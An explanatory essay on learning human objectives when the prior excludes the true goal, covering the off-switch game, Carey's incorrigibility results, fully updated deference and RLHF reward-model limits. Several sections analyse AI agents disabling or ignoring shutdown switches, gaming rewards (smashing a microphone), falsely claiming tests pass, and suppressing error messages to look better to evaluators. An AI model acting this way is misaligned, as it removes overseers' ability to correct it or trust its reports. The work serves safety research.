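A neighbour with exactly the same wishes keeps her dog in the garden, out of the robot's way. For her, "fast, clean" deserves a score of 1. The two owners agree about every possible world, but they need different utility functions over histories of plans and floors. If the first owner moves her dog to the garden, her utility function over these histories has to change too, even though her wishes stay the same.

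In Dewey's formula, the agent uses the distribution P₁ to predict which histories will follow from an action, while these separate beliefs inside a candidate U determine what a history is worth. Suppose the designers include two candidates, one for owners who care about the floor and the dog, as in U\*, and one for owners who care only about the floor. Both candidates assume that fast cleaning hurts the dog 2% of the time. The first scores "fast, clean" at 0.982 and careful cleaning at 0.96 on average, so the robot cleans fast even if it becomes certain that its owner cares about the dog.

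Experience need not correct this. Suppose the robot handles the household's post, and a vet's bill arrives after almost every fast clean. P₁ soon predicts the bills accurately, but a history's score stays the same unless the candidate specifies what a vet's bill indicates about the dog. The designers could write that inference into the candidate, so that histories with bills get lower scores. They could also include candidates with injury rates of 2%, 50% and 90% and let the bills shift probability among them, in which case the robot learns a fact about dogs by revising its probabilities over objectives.

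A function of histories can represent the owner's goal only in combination with beliefs that connect histories to the world. The designers' prior must therefore give nonzero probability to the right combination of values and beliefs, not just to the right values. If every candidate with the right values has the wrong beliefs, the learner can identify the owner's wishes perfectly and still choose the wrong plan. Hibbard proposes separating values from beliefs by having the agent first infer a model of its environment and then compute utility from that model.

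### Rewards that some experiment could reveal

Kosoy blames the failure in her two-hypothesis example on a reward that depends on labels in a model that have no observable difference between them. To fix this, she defines states by what the agent could observe. An *instrumental state* specifies the probability of each sequence of observations for every way the agent might act from now on. Two hidden states that agree on all these probabilities are the same instrumental state.

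An *instrumental reward function* gives each instrumental state a number, and it must be continuous and affine. Affine means that if a state is observably equivalent to a coin flip between two other states, its reward is the average of theirs. If the function weren't affine, the reward could depend on a difference that no experiment would reveal.

Kosoy proves that instrumental reward functions are exactly the ones that an agent can estimate by experiment. For any instrumental reward function, there is a policy that is certain to stop eventually, and a way to score the resulting history, such that the expected score equals the reward of the state in which the experiment began. Conversely, any such experiment with bounded scores defines an instrumental reward function.

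For the house robot, the experiment could be to uncover the microphone and listen once. Suppose the designers want a reward of 1 for a healthy dog and 0 for a hurt one. They can score silence at 8/7 and a sound at −2/7. The expected score is then 0.9 × 8/7 − 0.1 × 2/7 = 1 for a healthy dog and 0.2 × 8/7 − 0.8 × 2/7 = 0 for a hurt one. A single test is unreliable, but its expected score equals the intended reward. Covering the microphone with a cloth no longer helps the robot, because the experiment begins by removing the cloth.

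Smashing the microphone would help, though, because a broken microphone is always silent. This experiment would give a broken microphone 8/7, more than it would give a healthy dog. The designers would need a longer experiment that first makes a noise, checks that the microphone picks it up, and gives a low score if it doesn't. Requiring a reward to be instrumental rules out rewards that nobody could test, but the designers still have to choose a test that the agent cannot exploit.

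The agent does not have to run the experiment all the time, and sometimes it can't. Kosoy imagines an agent that makes paperclips inside a closed box by pulling levers on the outside. It can open a shutter to look in, but opening it makes the machinery move chaotically and ruins the paperclips. To produce and keep paperclips, the agent must leave the shutter closed most of the time, so it rarely sees the paperclips it values. In another of her examples, a robot has to sort gold and silver balls by weight without knowing which metal is heavier. It sees every ball clearly but cannot tell which arrangement earns the reward until it has weighed some.

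Kosoy proves a bound on Bayesian regret for settings like the second example. Her algorithm repeatedly samples a hypothesis from the posterior, acts on it for a while, then stops to run the reward experiment. The bound requires the experiment to have a limited expected length and every mistake to be reversible.

An instrumental state consists only of predictions about actions and observations, so each state of any world model that makes such predictions has a corresponding instrumental state. An instrumental reward function is therefore defined in every ontology with the same actions and observations. If the agent replaces its world model, it can compute the reward in the new one without matching new objects to old ones.

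But the set of possible observations stays fixed, which limits the goals such a function can express. Suppose the robot has no microphone and senses only the floor. If the dog's health never affects the floor readings, whatever the robot does, then a well dog and a hurt dog are the same instrumental state, and no instrumental reward function can assign them different values. Here φ merges worlds that the agent cannot tell apart. If the owner cares about the difference between them, the true objective is not expressible.

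Kosoy also describes *semi-instrumental* functions, which may depend on the history so far as well as on the current instrumental state. These would let the designers give "fast, clean" its score of 0.19 even without a microphone. But they are much less restrictive: for any policy and any prior, there is a semi-instrumental reward function under which that policy is optimal. The existence of one that fits an agent's behaviour is therefore no evidence that the agent is pursuing a goal in the world.

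### Histories that end

An agent's goal can also concern what happens after its last observation. Kosoy's example is a bodyguard robot that can save a person only by stepping in front of the bullets. Her framework assumes that observations continue forever. The simplest way to represent death is with a special observation that repeats forever afterwards, but this makes every death the same instrumental state with the same reward, so the robot's choice can't depend in the right way on whether the person escapes after the robot dies.

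*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) gives a general treatment of utilities over histories, including histories that end. Its version of AIXI takes a utility function on finite and infinite histories and chooses the policy with the highest expected utility under a mixture of computable environments, weighted towards simpler ones. In such a framework, designers could give a high utility to a history that ends with the bodyguard in the line of fire and the person running through an open door, and a low utility to one that ends with the bodyguard destroyed and the door locked. These utilities are forecasts about a part of the world that the agent will never observe, so it cannot correct them afterwards.

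Wyeth and Hutter require the utility function to be continuous, which means that a long enough initial part of an infinite history must determine its utility to any desired precision. They show that without continuity, there may be no optimal policy. For example, suppose an agent receives a single reward of 1 − 1/t if it first presses a button at step t, and nothing if it never presses. Pressing one step later is always better, so no policy is optimal. Continuity also rules out some natural goals. A utility of 1 if the robot never hurts the dog and 0 if it ever does is not continuous, because the robot could still hurt the dog after any finite stretch of good behaviour.

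Finite histories raise a further problem. Some programs in AIXI's mixture eventually stop making predictions, and no algorithm can identify and remove them all, so the probabilities of the next observation can add up to less than 1. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the missing probability tends to match the agent's chance of dying, which is how it is commonly interpreted. As an alternative, they treat it as ignorance about what comes next, and evaluate each policy by its expected utility under the least favourable distribution of the missing probability over continuations.

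How the agent interprets a history that stops can change which policy is best. In one of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, an agent chooses at every step between a reward of 1 and a reward of 2, and each choice of 2 brings a one-half chance that the history stops before the reward arrives. The reward at step t has weight 2⁻ᵗ. If stopping means death and the agent gets nothing more, always choosing 2 is worth 2/3 and always choosing 1 is worth 1. If stopping means only that the prediction has run out, and every possible reward is 1 or 2, the worst continuation still gives a reward of 1 at each remaining step. Always choosing 2 is then worth 4/3, so the agent prefers it. Wyeth and Hutter concede that ignorance does not in itself justify assuming the worst, and they suggest looking for a principled way to redistribute the missing probability instead.

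## What does Bayesian learning do when the true objective has zero prior probability?

If a robot's prior assigns zero probability to its owner's true objective, U\*, no amount of evidence can raise that probability. A zero prior gives a zero posterior, which then serves as the prior for the next piece of evidence.

The statistician Dennis Lindley therefore advised against giving a hypothesis probability 0 or 1 unless logic alone settles it. He named this Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell's plea to the Church of Scotland in 1650 to "think it possible that you may be mistaken". In Lindley's example, someone who gives zero probability to the moon being made of green cheese will still not believe it when astronauts bring back samples of the cheese. If they had given it a probability of even one in a million, the samples would change their mind.

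The designers of a value learner can follow Cromwell's rule only for objectives that their domain can express, and the house robot's domain cannot express U\*.

### Where the probability goes

The candidates' probabilities must still add up to 1, so the remaining candidates share all of it. To see which of them gains, suppose the owner makes a series of independent choices. Let P₀(c) be the true probability that she chooses c, and Pᵤ(c) the probability that candidate u gives to that choice. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how badly u predicts her:

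D(P₀ ‖ Pᵤ) = Σ P₀(c) × log( P₀(c) / Pᵤ(c) ), summed over the choices.

It is zero if the predictions are exactly right and positive otherwise. Each observed choice c multiplies the odds of u against a rival v by Pᵤ(c)/Pᵥ(c). After n choices, the logarithm of the odds has therefore grown on average by

n × [ D(P₀ ‖ Pᵥ) − D(P₀ ‖ Pᵤ) ].

If u has a smaller divergence than v, the odds of u relative to v grow exponentially, even if both are wrong. If the list of candidates is finite and one is closer than all the others, the learner becomes almost certain of that one.

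Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed that under certain conditions the posterior is eventually confined to a set he called the asymptotic carrier. This set contains only the true value if the model is correct, but it may contain several points if the model is incorrect, in which case the posterior may never converge.

In the earlier mopping example, one candidate gives a request to mop probability 0.9 each day, and the other gives it 0.1. Suppose the owner asks only when the dog is out, which happens at random on half of all days. Both candidates are equally far from the truth. Each day with a request multiplies the odds in favor of the first candidate by 9, and each day without one divides them by 9. After 100 days, ten more days with a request than without would be unremarkable, and would put the odds at 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion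 to one. A later run of days without requests can bring the odds back to even and then push them just as far the other way, so the robot is nearly certain most of the time but keeps switching between the candidates.

Berk (1970), in *Consistency a Posteriori*, later found conditions under which the posterior converges to a single point even if the model is wrong. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics*, proved that the posterior concentrates near the points in the prior's support with the smallest divergence from the truth, and showed how fast. They assume independent observations from one distribution, enough prior probability close to the best point, and a limit on the model's complexity. Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin (2013), in *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models*, give examples in which the usual requirement of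 prior probability near the best point isn't sufficient on its own.

Bayesian learning can still recover the quantity of interest when part of the model is wrong. Kleijn and van der Vaart show that a Bayesian who assumes normally distributed errors can recover the correct regression curve when the errors have another distribution. In that case the correct curve is still in the prior's support, whereas the house robot's prior excludes the true objective.

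The assumption of independent observations may also fail once a learner acts, because its actions influence what it sees next. Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto (2019), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models*, study an agent that acts, observes the consequence and updates a possibly wrong model in every period. They note that the agent's actions sometimes never settle.

### What the house robot learns

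Suppose the owner picks one of the robot's three plans each day, and always picks careful cleaning. The robot has three candidate objectives with equal prior probabilities. "Clean is good" assigns 1 to a clean floor and 0 to a dirty one, "dirty is good" assigns the reverse, and "indifference" assigns both the same value. The designers model the owner as Boltzmann-rational, meaning they assume she picks each plan with probability proportional to exp(β × its value), with β = 5.

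Under "clean is good", fast cleaning, careful cleaning and doing nothing are worth 1, 0.9 and 0. The candidate therefore assigns careful cleaning a probability of e^4.5/(e^5 + e^4.5 + 1), or about 0.376. Since the owner always makes the same choice, a candidate's divergence is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigns to that choice.

| Candidate | Probability of careful cleaning | Divergence | True expected utility if the robot acts on it |
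|---|---|---|---|
| Clean is good | 0.376 | 0.98 | 0.19 |
| Indifference | 0.333 | 1.10 | 0.58 |
| Dirty is good | 0.011 | 4.52 | 0.60 |

The figure for indifference assumes that the robot picks a plan at random. Three choices by the owner favour "clean is good" over "dirty is good" by about 41,000 to 1. Indifference takes longer to rule out because its predictions are nearly as good as those of "clean is good", but after fifty choices the odds against it are about 410 to 1. The robot is then 99.8% sure of "clean is good" and picks fast cleaning, which it has never seen the owner choose.

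The better a candidate predicts the owner, the worse the robot does by acting on it. Divergence measures only how well a candidate predicts past choices. "Clean is good" predicts them best because it gives careful cleaning a high value, even though it gives fast cleaning a slightly higher one. Evidence makes the robot do worse here. With no evidence, the candidates average out to indifference, and a random plan is worth 0.58. After a single choice by the owner, the average favours clean floors, and the robot switches to a plan worth 0.19.

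Adding more candidates on the same domain would not help. Among all functions of the floor, the one that best predicts the owner's choices assigns a clean floor a value 0.44 higher than a dirty one and gives careful cleaning a probability of 0.42. It still ranks fast cleaning first and predicts that she will choose it 52% of the time. She never chooses fast cleaning, so a designer who compared the predictions with her choices could notice the misfit. But the posterior only compares the candidates with one another, and the Boltzmann model allows for mistakes, so the robot treats her daily choice of careful cleaning as a small, frequent error.

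If the robot could represent the dog, careful cleaning would have a probability of 0.84 under U\*. Even if the prior odds of U\* against "clean is good" were one to a million, U\* would become the more probable of the two after eighteen choices.

Giving the true objective positive prior probability isn't always enough for Bayesian learning to identify it. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) describes an "inference ceiling" that can arise when an action is optimal under two goals. Suppose a person chooses at random among her optimal actions, and her true goal has one optimal action while a rival goal has that action and one other. If the two goals start out equally likely, seeing her take the shared action raises the true goal's probability only to 2/3. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) shows that even when the true reward is in the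 prior, a robot that is wrong about which options a person considered can come to believe the opposite of the truth.

### Why certainty removes the reason to defer

The owner could still stop the robot if it let her. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines whether an agent has a reason to let a person stop it. In the game, a robot is considering an action worth U to a person. The person knows U, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or announce the action and wait for the person to either let it proceed or switch it off.

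A rational person lets the robot proceed exactly when U is at least 0. Waiting is then worth the expected value of max(U, 0), whereas deciding alone is worth only the larger of E[U] and 0. The difference is the robot's incentive to wait:

Δ = min( E[U | U > 0] × P(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] × P(U < 0) ).

Δ is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot is unsure whether the action is good or bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to the value of information, because the person's decision shows the robot whether U is positive. If the robot is certain of U, waiting is optimal only if the person is rational. Their example is a car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car knows what it should do and the toddler is likely to make a mistake, so it would be irresponsible for the car to offer the toddler an off switch.

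Suppose the house robot proposes fast cleaning, and switching it off would leave the floor dirty and the dog well. Relative to switching off, fast cleaning is worth 1 under "clean is good", −1 under "dirty is good" and 0 under indifference. Its true value is 0.19 − 0.6 = −0.41, so the owner would switch the robot off.

With equal priors and a rational owner, Δ is 1/3. As the robot watches her choose careful cleaning, "dirty is good" becomes less probable, so Δ shrinks. After fifty choices, Δ is about 10⁻⁷⁷.

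If the robot models the owner as sometimes pressing the switch by mistake, waiting can be worse than acting. Under a Boltzmann model with β = 5, an owner who likes clean floors would stop fast cleaning with probability 0.0067, and one who likes dirty floors would stop it with probability 0.9933. Waiting is therefore better than acting only while the odds of "clean is good" against "dirty is good" are below e⁵, or about 148 to 1. After one choice of careful cleaning, the odds are 34 to 1, and the robot waits. After a second, they are about 1,190 to 1, and the robot cleans fast without waiting.

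The robot calculates that it would gain less than 0.007 by disabling the switch, so even a small penalty for doing so would make it wait. But it would be waiting only to avoid the penalty, because it no longer expects to learn anything useful from the owner.

Now suppose the switch cannot be disabled, and the owner presses it after the robot has seen her choose careful cleaning fifty times. After one press, "clean is good" is still ahead of indifference by 5.5 to 1. A second press puts indifference ahead by about 14 to 1, so the robot concludes that she doesn't care about the floor, even though she pressed the switch to protect the dog.

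*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) describes a similar danger in systems that modify themselves. While improving its score on a narrow measure, such a system could discard the features it needs to represent concepts such as consent or harm. Corrections involving those concepts would then look like noise or isolated exceptions. The argument is theoretical, with experiments as illustrations, and the paper claims no validation on deployed systems.

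### Missing and superfluous features

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) tests what happens when a robot uses the wrong features to learn a person's reward from their orders. In each round of the simulation, the person orders one of ten actions, and the robot decides whether to obey. The person's true reward is a weighted sum of features. The robot estimates the weights from past orders and takes the action its estimate ranks highest.

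A robot with a correct model can help a person by disobeying, because people sometimes order the wrong action and a robot that has learned their preferences can choose a better one. Milli and colleagues prove that a robot using the average of a correct posterior does at least as well, in expectation, as one that always obeys, and that the two behave identically only if the person never makes a mistake.

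A robot that lacks features that affect the true reward obeys less often than it would with the right model, and it can do worse than a robot that always obeys. A robot with unnecessary features obeys more often than it would with the right model, still outperforms one that always obeys, and eventually learns the true reward. Milli and colleagues conclude that designers should err on the side of too many features.

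One of their lemmas helps explain the effect of missing features. A robot of this kind follows an order only if some candidate reward makes the ordered action optimal. In their example, three actions have feature values (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1). No weights rank the middle action above both others, so the robot never follows an order to take it. Similarly, no floor utility ranks careful cleaning strictly first. If the owner orders careful cleaning on the first day, a robot with a strict preference about the floor will disobey.

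These experiments support the advice to include extra features only for a robot that also has all the relevant ones. They don't cover a robot with both superfluous and missing features, such as a house robot that tracks the colour of the walls and the time of day but not the dog.

Some ways of estimating the reward are safer than others. A robot that ignores the prior and uses the weights that make the past orders most probable takes the same actions even if it has the wrong value of β. It is also at least as likely as any other robot of this type to obey the first order. These advantages don't extend to orders that no candidate can explain.

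### When the reward function itself is wrong

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that the robot's beliefs about U are correct. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) drops that assumption. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) is a type of game, now often called an assistance game, in which a person and a machine share an objective that only the person knows. An agent is *corrigible*, roughly, if it lets people correct it or shut it down.

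In Carey's game, a parameter θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and only the person knows its value. A risky action is worth 2 − 52θ, which is 2 if θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1. A safe action is always worth 1. With probability 0.1, a programming error has flipped a sign, and the robot calculates the risky action's value as 2 + 52θ. That exceeds 1 for both values of θ, so the faulty robot takes the risky action whatever the person orders and whatever it believes about θ. With probability 0.05, the robot is faulty and θ is 1, so the person receives −50, which contributes −2.5 to the game's expected value. The other cases can contribute at most 1.9, so the expected value is negative however the person plays.

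An option to order a shutdown doesn't help, because shutdown is worth 0 and the faulty robot thinks that continuing is worth 2 or 54. The robot is uncertain about θ, as the theory recommends, but continuing is better than stopping under every value of θ it considers.

Carey then tried several repairs:

- If the robot has a hard-coded rule to obey shutdown orders, the person can secure an expected value of 0.9. But if the robot can avoid the state in which the switch works, it does so, and the expected value is negative again.
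- If the robot gets a large reward for shutting down, it shuts down even when its reward function is correct, so it achieves nothing.
- If the reward for shutting down equals whatever the robot would have expected from continuing, the result depends on trifles. The repair works if avoiding the switch has a small cost and fails if it brings a small benefit, for instance because the robot can use the switch's parts for something else.

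Carey's main examples use a sign error, but he notes that a trivial change to them would produce the same problem from a wrong prior. The earlier theorems don't apply because they require a correct posterior. He argues that an agent could rely on them only if it were uncertain about everything that might matter, which is intractable with exact Bayesian reasoning and would require great foresight from designers using approximations.

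In another of his examples, a person repeatedly chooses a good action over a bad one, but the robot represents both as the same action and performs the bad one whenever it decides to take that action. Milli and colleagues had proposed a trial period in which the robot obeys and checks how well its model fits the orders. This robot would pass the check perfectly, because it sees the person take the one action it predicts. It would then choose the bad action forever. If the good action were shutting down, the robot could permanently ignore shutdown orders while its model appeared to fit every order.

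### Fully updated deference

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) raise a broader objection, called the problem of *fully updated deference*. An uncertain agent might defer to people because they know something about its objective that it doesn't. But it could also resist shutdown, learn what they know by observing them, and then pursue the objective itself. An agent that foresees this option has a reason to resist shutdown before it has learned anything.

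A small version of the off-switch game shows the incentive to disable the switch. Suppose "clean is good" and "dirty is good" are equally likely, and the owner makes Boltzmann errors with β = 5. Waiting for her decision is worth 0.5 × 0.9933 − 0.5 × 0.0067 = 0.4933. If the robot can instead disable the switch, find out for certain which objective is right, and then act or switch itself off, its expected value is 0.5. It therefore slightly prefers to disable the switch. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), the paper that introduced the game already contained a warning that other sources of the same information could have this effect.

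*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) reports an exchange about this argument between Stuart Russell, a co-author of the off-switch paper, and Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI. In the article's example, an AI is certain that people want the universe filled with paperclips and is unsure only about the colour. Once it learns their favourite colour, it has no reason to let them stop it.

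Russell replied that an AI could become certain of such a bad objective only if its prior gave every other objective zero probability. He added that if the prior excludes the true objective but includes another that secures 99.9% of the achievable utility, people would probably still do far better than by their own efforts. He also pointed out that continuing to observe is an action. It might use scarce resources or block a railway line, so the AI would have a reason to ask permission for that too, unless it knew observing was harmless.

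Yudkowsky answered that the AI, even without being certain, stops deferring once it expects no further evidence to be worth obtaining, and that it can foresee that point. He expects any learning rule that people can currently state to end up far from human values. A perfect rule would produce an AI that nobody needed to stop, but even that AI wouldn't let people edit the rule.

Both sides accept that a sufficiently bad prior leads to resistance, but they disagree about how bad a realistic prior would be. Russell's 99.9% refers to the value that the AI achieves, whereas Bayesian learning selects for accurate prediction of human choices. The house robot ends up with the candidate that best predicts its owner, and achieves 0.19 when 0.96 was available. Russell's near-miss reply therefore needs a separate reason to think that objectives that predict human choices well also lead to good actions.

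This is arguably a problem with the prior, not with uncertainty itself. If U\* has positive probability and the agent's beliefs are well calibrated, the agent will tend to resist shutdown only when shutdown would be a mistake. But many people want an off switch because they expect the prior to contain errors, and an agent that defers only when its prior is right gives them no protection against those errors.

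*CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* examines other assumptions behind the off-switch result. In a game of 100 rounds, a robot that is told to shut down after proposing one action does better to skip a round and then propose a different action. Corrigibility returns if the person can also answer "wait". Human error and the utility lost by asking for permission cause further failures. The paper finds it somewhat reassuring that its incorrigible agents usually pause or seek more information, and are unlikely to carry out the plan that the person has just rejected. A commenter argues that human error does little harm if the robot knows exactly how people err, and that the serious problems come from a wrong model of people or a wrong prior over their values. The house robot supports this point, since it carries out the harmful plan without asking.

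### Later results

More recent work has refined these conditions without removing the dependence on the prior. *The Veto Variable* (September 2026) still makes deference conditional on calibrated uncertainty and sufficiently rational human decisions, and cites Carey's objection. *The Oversight Game* (2025) reports that Garber and colleagues extended the off-switch game to players with private information and found that even aligned agents may resist shutdown.

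*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) is more optimistic. It treats a shutdown request as a credible signal that something is wrong. Because a catastrophe would be so harmful, many agents would then want to be shut down. This requires the agent to start with a nonzero probability for some hypothesis under which continuing would be catastrophic, because a request cannot raise a probability of zero. The house robot has no hypothesis about harm to the dog, so a request from its owner can only change its beliefs about floors.

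Other researchers give deference a value of its own. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats a shutdown command as an emergency stop whose utility doesn't depend on the task. Nayebi, in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, ranks five utility functions in strict order of priority: deference, keeping the switch accessible, truthfulness, low impact and the task. No gain on the task can outweigh a loss of deference, so a mistaken belief about what the owner wants for the floor no longer gives the robot a reason to disable the switch. He proves exact corrigibility for a single round of the off-switch game in which the agent can observe only part of the situation.

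This design needs a much smaller part of the ontology to be right. It resembles Carey's proposal for a small, verified shutdown module that works even if the rest of the system contains errors. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* defines a switch as working if the agent ends up off after waiting and then receiving an "off" command. A robot whose ontology did not distinguish a connected switch from a disconnected one would still be unable to tell whether it had kept the switch working.

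## Do reward models trained on text have the same limit?

Developers of chatbots and coding agents often learn an objective from comparisons, in a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They start with a language model that already imitates good answers. People, or AI judges that follow written principles, then read two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. A second network, the reward model, takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score r. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the usual way to train it, which is to adjust the network until the recorded choices are as probable as possible under the Bradley–Terry model:

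P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))).

This is Boltzmann-rational choice between two options, with β = 1. The developers then train the language model to write answers that score highly. The reward model is one fitted function rather than a set of probabilities over many candidates, but every function its network could have learned is a function of text.

Suppose a coding agent reports, "I fixed the date parser, and all 42 tests pass," in two possible worlds, one where it ran the tests and they passed, and another where it never ran them. The user would give the first world a utility of 1 and the second 0.2, but the reward model receives the same text in both and must return the same score, however large the network is. U\* therefore fails the factoring test.

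The effect on behaviour is the same as with the house robot. Suppose the tests would pass after 70% of the agent's fixes, and the agent can report only a pass, which scores s, or a failure, which scores t. If it runs the tests and reports truthfully, it averages 0.7s + 0.3t. If it skips the tests, it gets s by always reporting a pass or t by always reporting a failure. The truthful average can't exceed the larger of s and t, so truthful reporting can at best tie for first.

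Real agents make such claims. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) starts from cases where a user challenged a claim and the agent then admitted it was wrong or unsupported. One agent said it had fixed a database's initialisation, but its routine discarded every SQL statement.

Mason and Anand (2026), in *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, turn the point about identical inputs into a theorem. Their supervisor can check an answer only if the check fits within a fixed budget. Suppose the same answer is correct in one world and fabricated in another, and checking it would exceed the budget in both. The supervisor then sees the same thing in both worlds and must give the same reward. Mason and Anand conclude that no learning algorithm, whatever the model's size, can use this reward to learn to give the answer in the first world and abstain in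 the second.

That conclusion goes somewhat further than the premises allow. Equal rewards give the model no incentive to treat the two cases differently, but a model that learned honesty on questions the supervisor could check might also be honest on questions the supervisor can't check. Mason and Anand also limit the theorem to supervision of a system in use, because people who label training data can spend as long as they like on each answer.

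The wording of a report often contains clues to whether it is true. In Mason and Anand's tests, fabricated answers tended to be longer, and length alone gave an AUC of 0.63. The AUC is the probability that a signal ranks a random fabrication above a random genuine answer, so guessing gives 0.5. Combinations of text features never exceeded 0.70. A larger reward model might find better clues, but training would then favour answers without them.

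### Preferences that depend on something the model does not see

In the coding example, the evaluators know no more than the reward model receives, but in other cases they do. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, define *hidden context* as information that affects people's choices but is missing from the reward model's input. It could be a rater's income or the instructions the rater was following. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) adds the rater's state at the time, since the available datasets typically contain only prompts, answers and choices.

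Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions and can either mention or omit the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students. Suppose 80% of the raters are well off and assign a utility of 0.9 to mentioning the grant and 1 to omitting it, while the other 20% assign 1 to mentioning it and 0 to omitting it. Mentioning the grant has the higher mean utility, 0.92 compared with 0.8, but 80% of the comparisons favour omitting it, so the reward model scores the omission higher.

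No function of the text can give the mention its correct value for both groups. The mean utility is a function of the text, but the reward model failed to learn that too. A network trained with squared-error loss on numerical ratings would have learned it.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a reward model trained on comparisons ranks answers by their Borda counts, a voting rule named after the 18th-century scholar Jean-Charles de Borda. An answer's Borda count is the average probability that a rater prefers it to an answer drawn at random from the whole set:

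BC(a) = (1/m) × Σ P(a preferred to b), summed over all m answers b.

The set includes a itself, and the tie between a and itself counts as one half. The following example, with two groups of raters, shows how the Borda count can differ from both the mean utility and the majority's preference.

| Answer | Utility for 60% of raters | Utility for 40% of raters | Mean utility | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
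| A | 1 | 0.3 | 0.72 | 0.57 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.63 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.22 | 0.30 |

Answer A has the highest mean utility, and 60% of raters prefer it to each of the others. But B has the highest Borda count, because everyone prefers B to C. If the developers had left C out of the comparisons, A would have come first, with a Borda count of 0.55 against B's 0.45. The learned ranking of two answers can therefore depend on which other answers the raters saw.

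The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons, pairs chosen uniformly at random, and a learner that can choose any function on the set of answers. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) points out that a real learner has few comparisons and must generalise from them with a particular kind of network, so its ranking may not match the Borda counts. Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that the ranking agrees with mean utility if the hidden context adds independent noise with the same distribution to each answer's utility and the noise meets a mild condition.

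In general, no method can recover the order of mean utilities from pairwise choices, because a rater who strongly prefers A and one who barely prefers it make the same choice. According to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), developers need rankings of at least three answers to identify hidden types of rater. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) shows that direct preference optimisation, which trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model, also follows the Borda count.

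The loss has a limit if each rater is Boltzmann-rational and utilities lie between 0 and 1. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) proves that the best answer's mean utility is then at most

[ (β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β) ]²

times that of the answer with the highest Borda count. The factor is about 1.2 for β = 1 and 6.4 for β = 5. Noisier raters give a better guarantee because they make fewer mistakes when the difference between two answers is large, so the frequency of their mistakes carries information about the strength of their preferences.

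Siththaranjan and colleagues also propose a reward model that returns a distribution of scores for each answer. They tested it on a dataset from Anthropic in which some raters chose the more helpful answer and others the more harmless one. In one version, the text explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% for the two combined. A standard reward model trained on the combined data scored a harmful answer above a safe one for 25.1% of the jailbreak prompts tested, which are written to get around a chatbot's safeguards. Ranking answers by the low end of their distributions reduced that share to 13.4% in the best version, while accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68.2% to 66.2%.

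The method relies on disagreement between choices, so it would not help with the date parser. If all the raters trust the sentence about the 42 tests, their choices give no sign that anything is missing.

### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) studies evaluators who themselves lack information. The evaluator sees some observations, forms a belief about what happened, and compares two runs by their expected value under that belief. Standard RLHF treats these choices as if the evaluator had seen everything. With unlimited comparisons, and if each state always produces the same observation, RLHF learns to score a run by how good it looks to the evaluator.

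In one of their examples, an agent has to install graphics drivers and then a software package called CUDA. It can suppress error messages, in which case a failed CUDA installation leaves the same log as no attempt at all. For illustration, suppose a success is worth 1, no attempt 0, a failure with a visible error −0.6 and a failure with a suppressed error −1. Installation succeeds half the time. An evaluator who finds no message about CUDA thinks there is a probability h that the agent suppressed an error, and so values the run at −h. With h = 0.2, the plans compare as follows:

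| Plan | True value | Value as it looks to the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Install and show errors | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Install and suppress errors | 0 | 0.4 |
| Don't install | 0 | −0.2 |

Suppressing errors ranks first whenever h is below 0.6. If the evaluator knew that the agent always suppressed errors, they would recognise the missing message as a failure, and the plan would lose its advantage. Lang and colleagues show that apparent and true values match for an ideal reasoner who knows the agent's exact policy, but they call this case unrealistic.

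They name two ways in which a policy can go wrong relative to a truly optimal one. In *deceptive inflation*, the policy looks better than the optimal one, and the evaluator overestimates it more. In *overjustification*, the evaluator underestimates the policy less, but it actually performs worse, for example by producing a long log that the user doesn't want to read.

A policy's apparent value equals its true value plus the average overestimate minus the average underestimate. If a suboptimal policy looks better than the optimal one, it must have a larger average overestimate or a smaller average underestimate. Lang and colleagues therefore prove that at least one of the two faults must occur when RLHF selects a suboptimal policy and the optimal policy doesn't look best. The theorem assumes that each state always produces the same observation.

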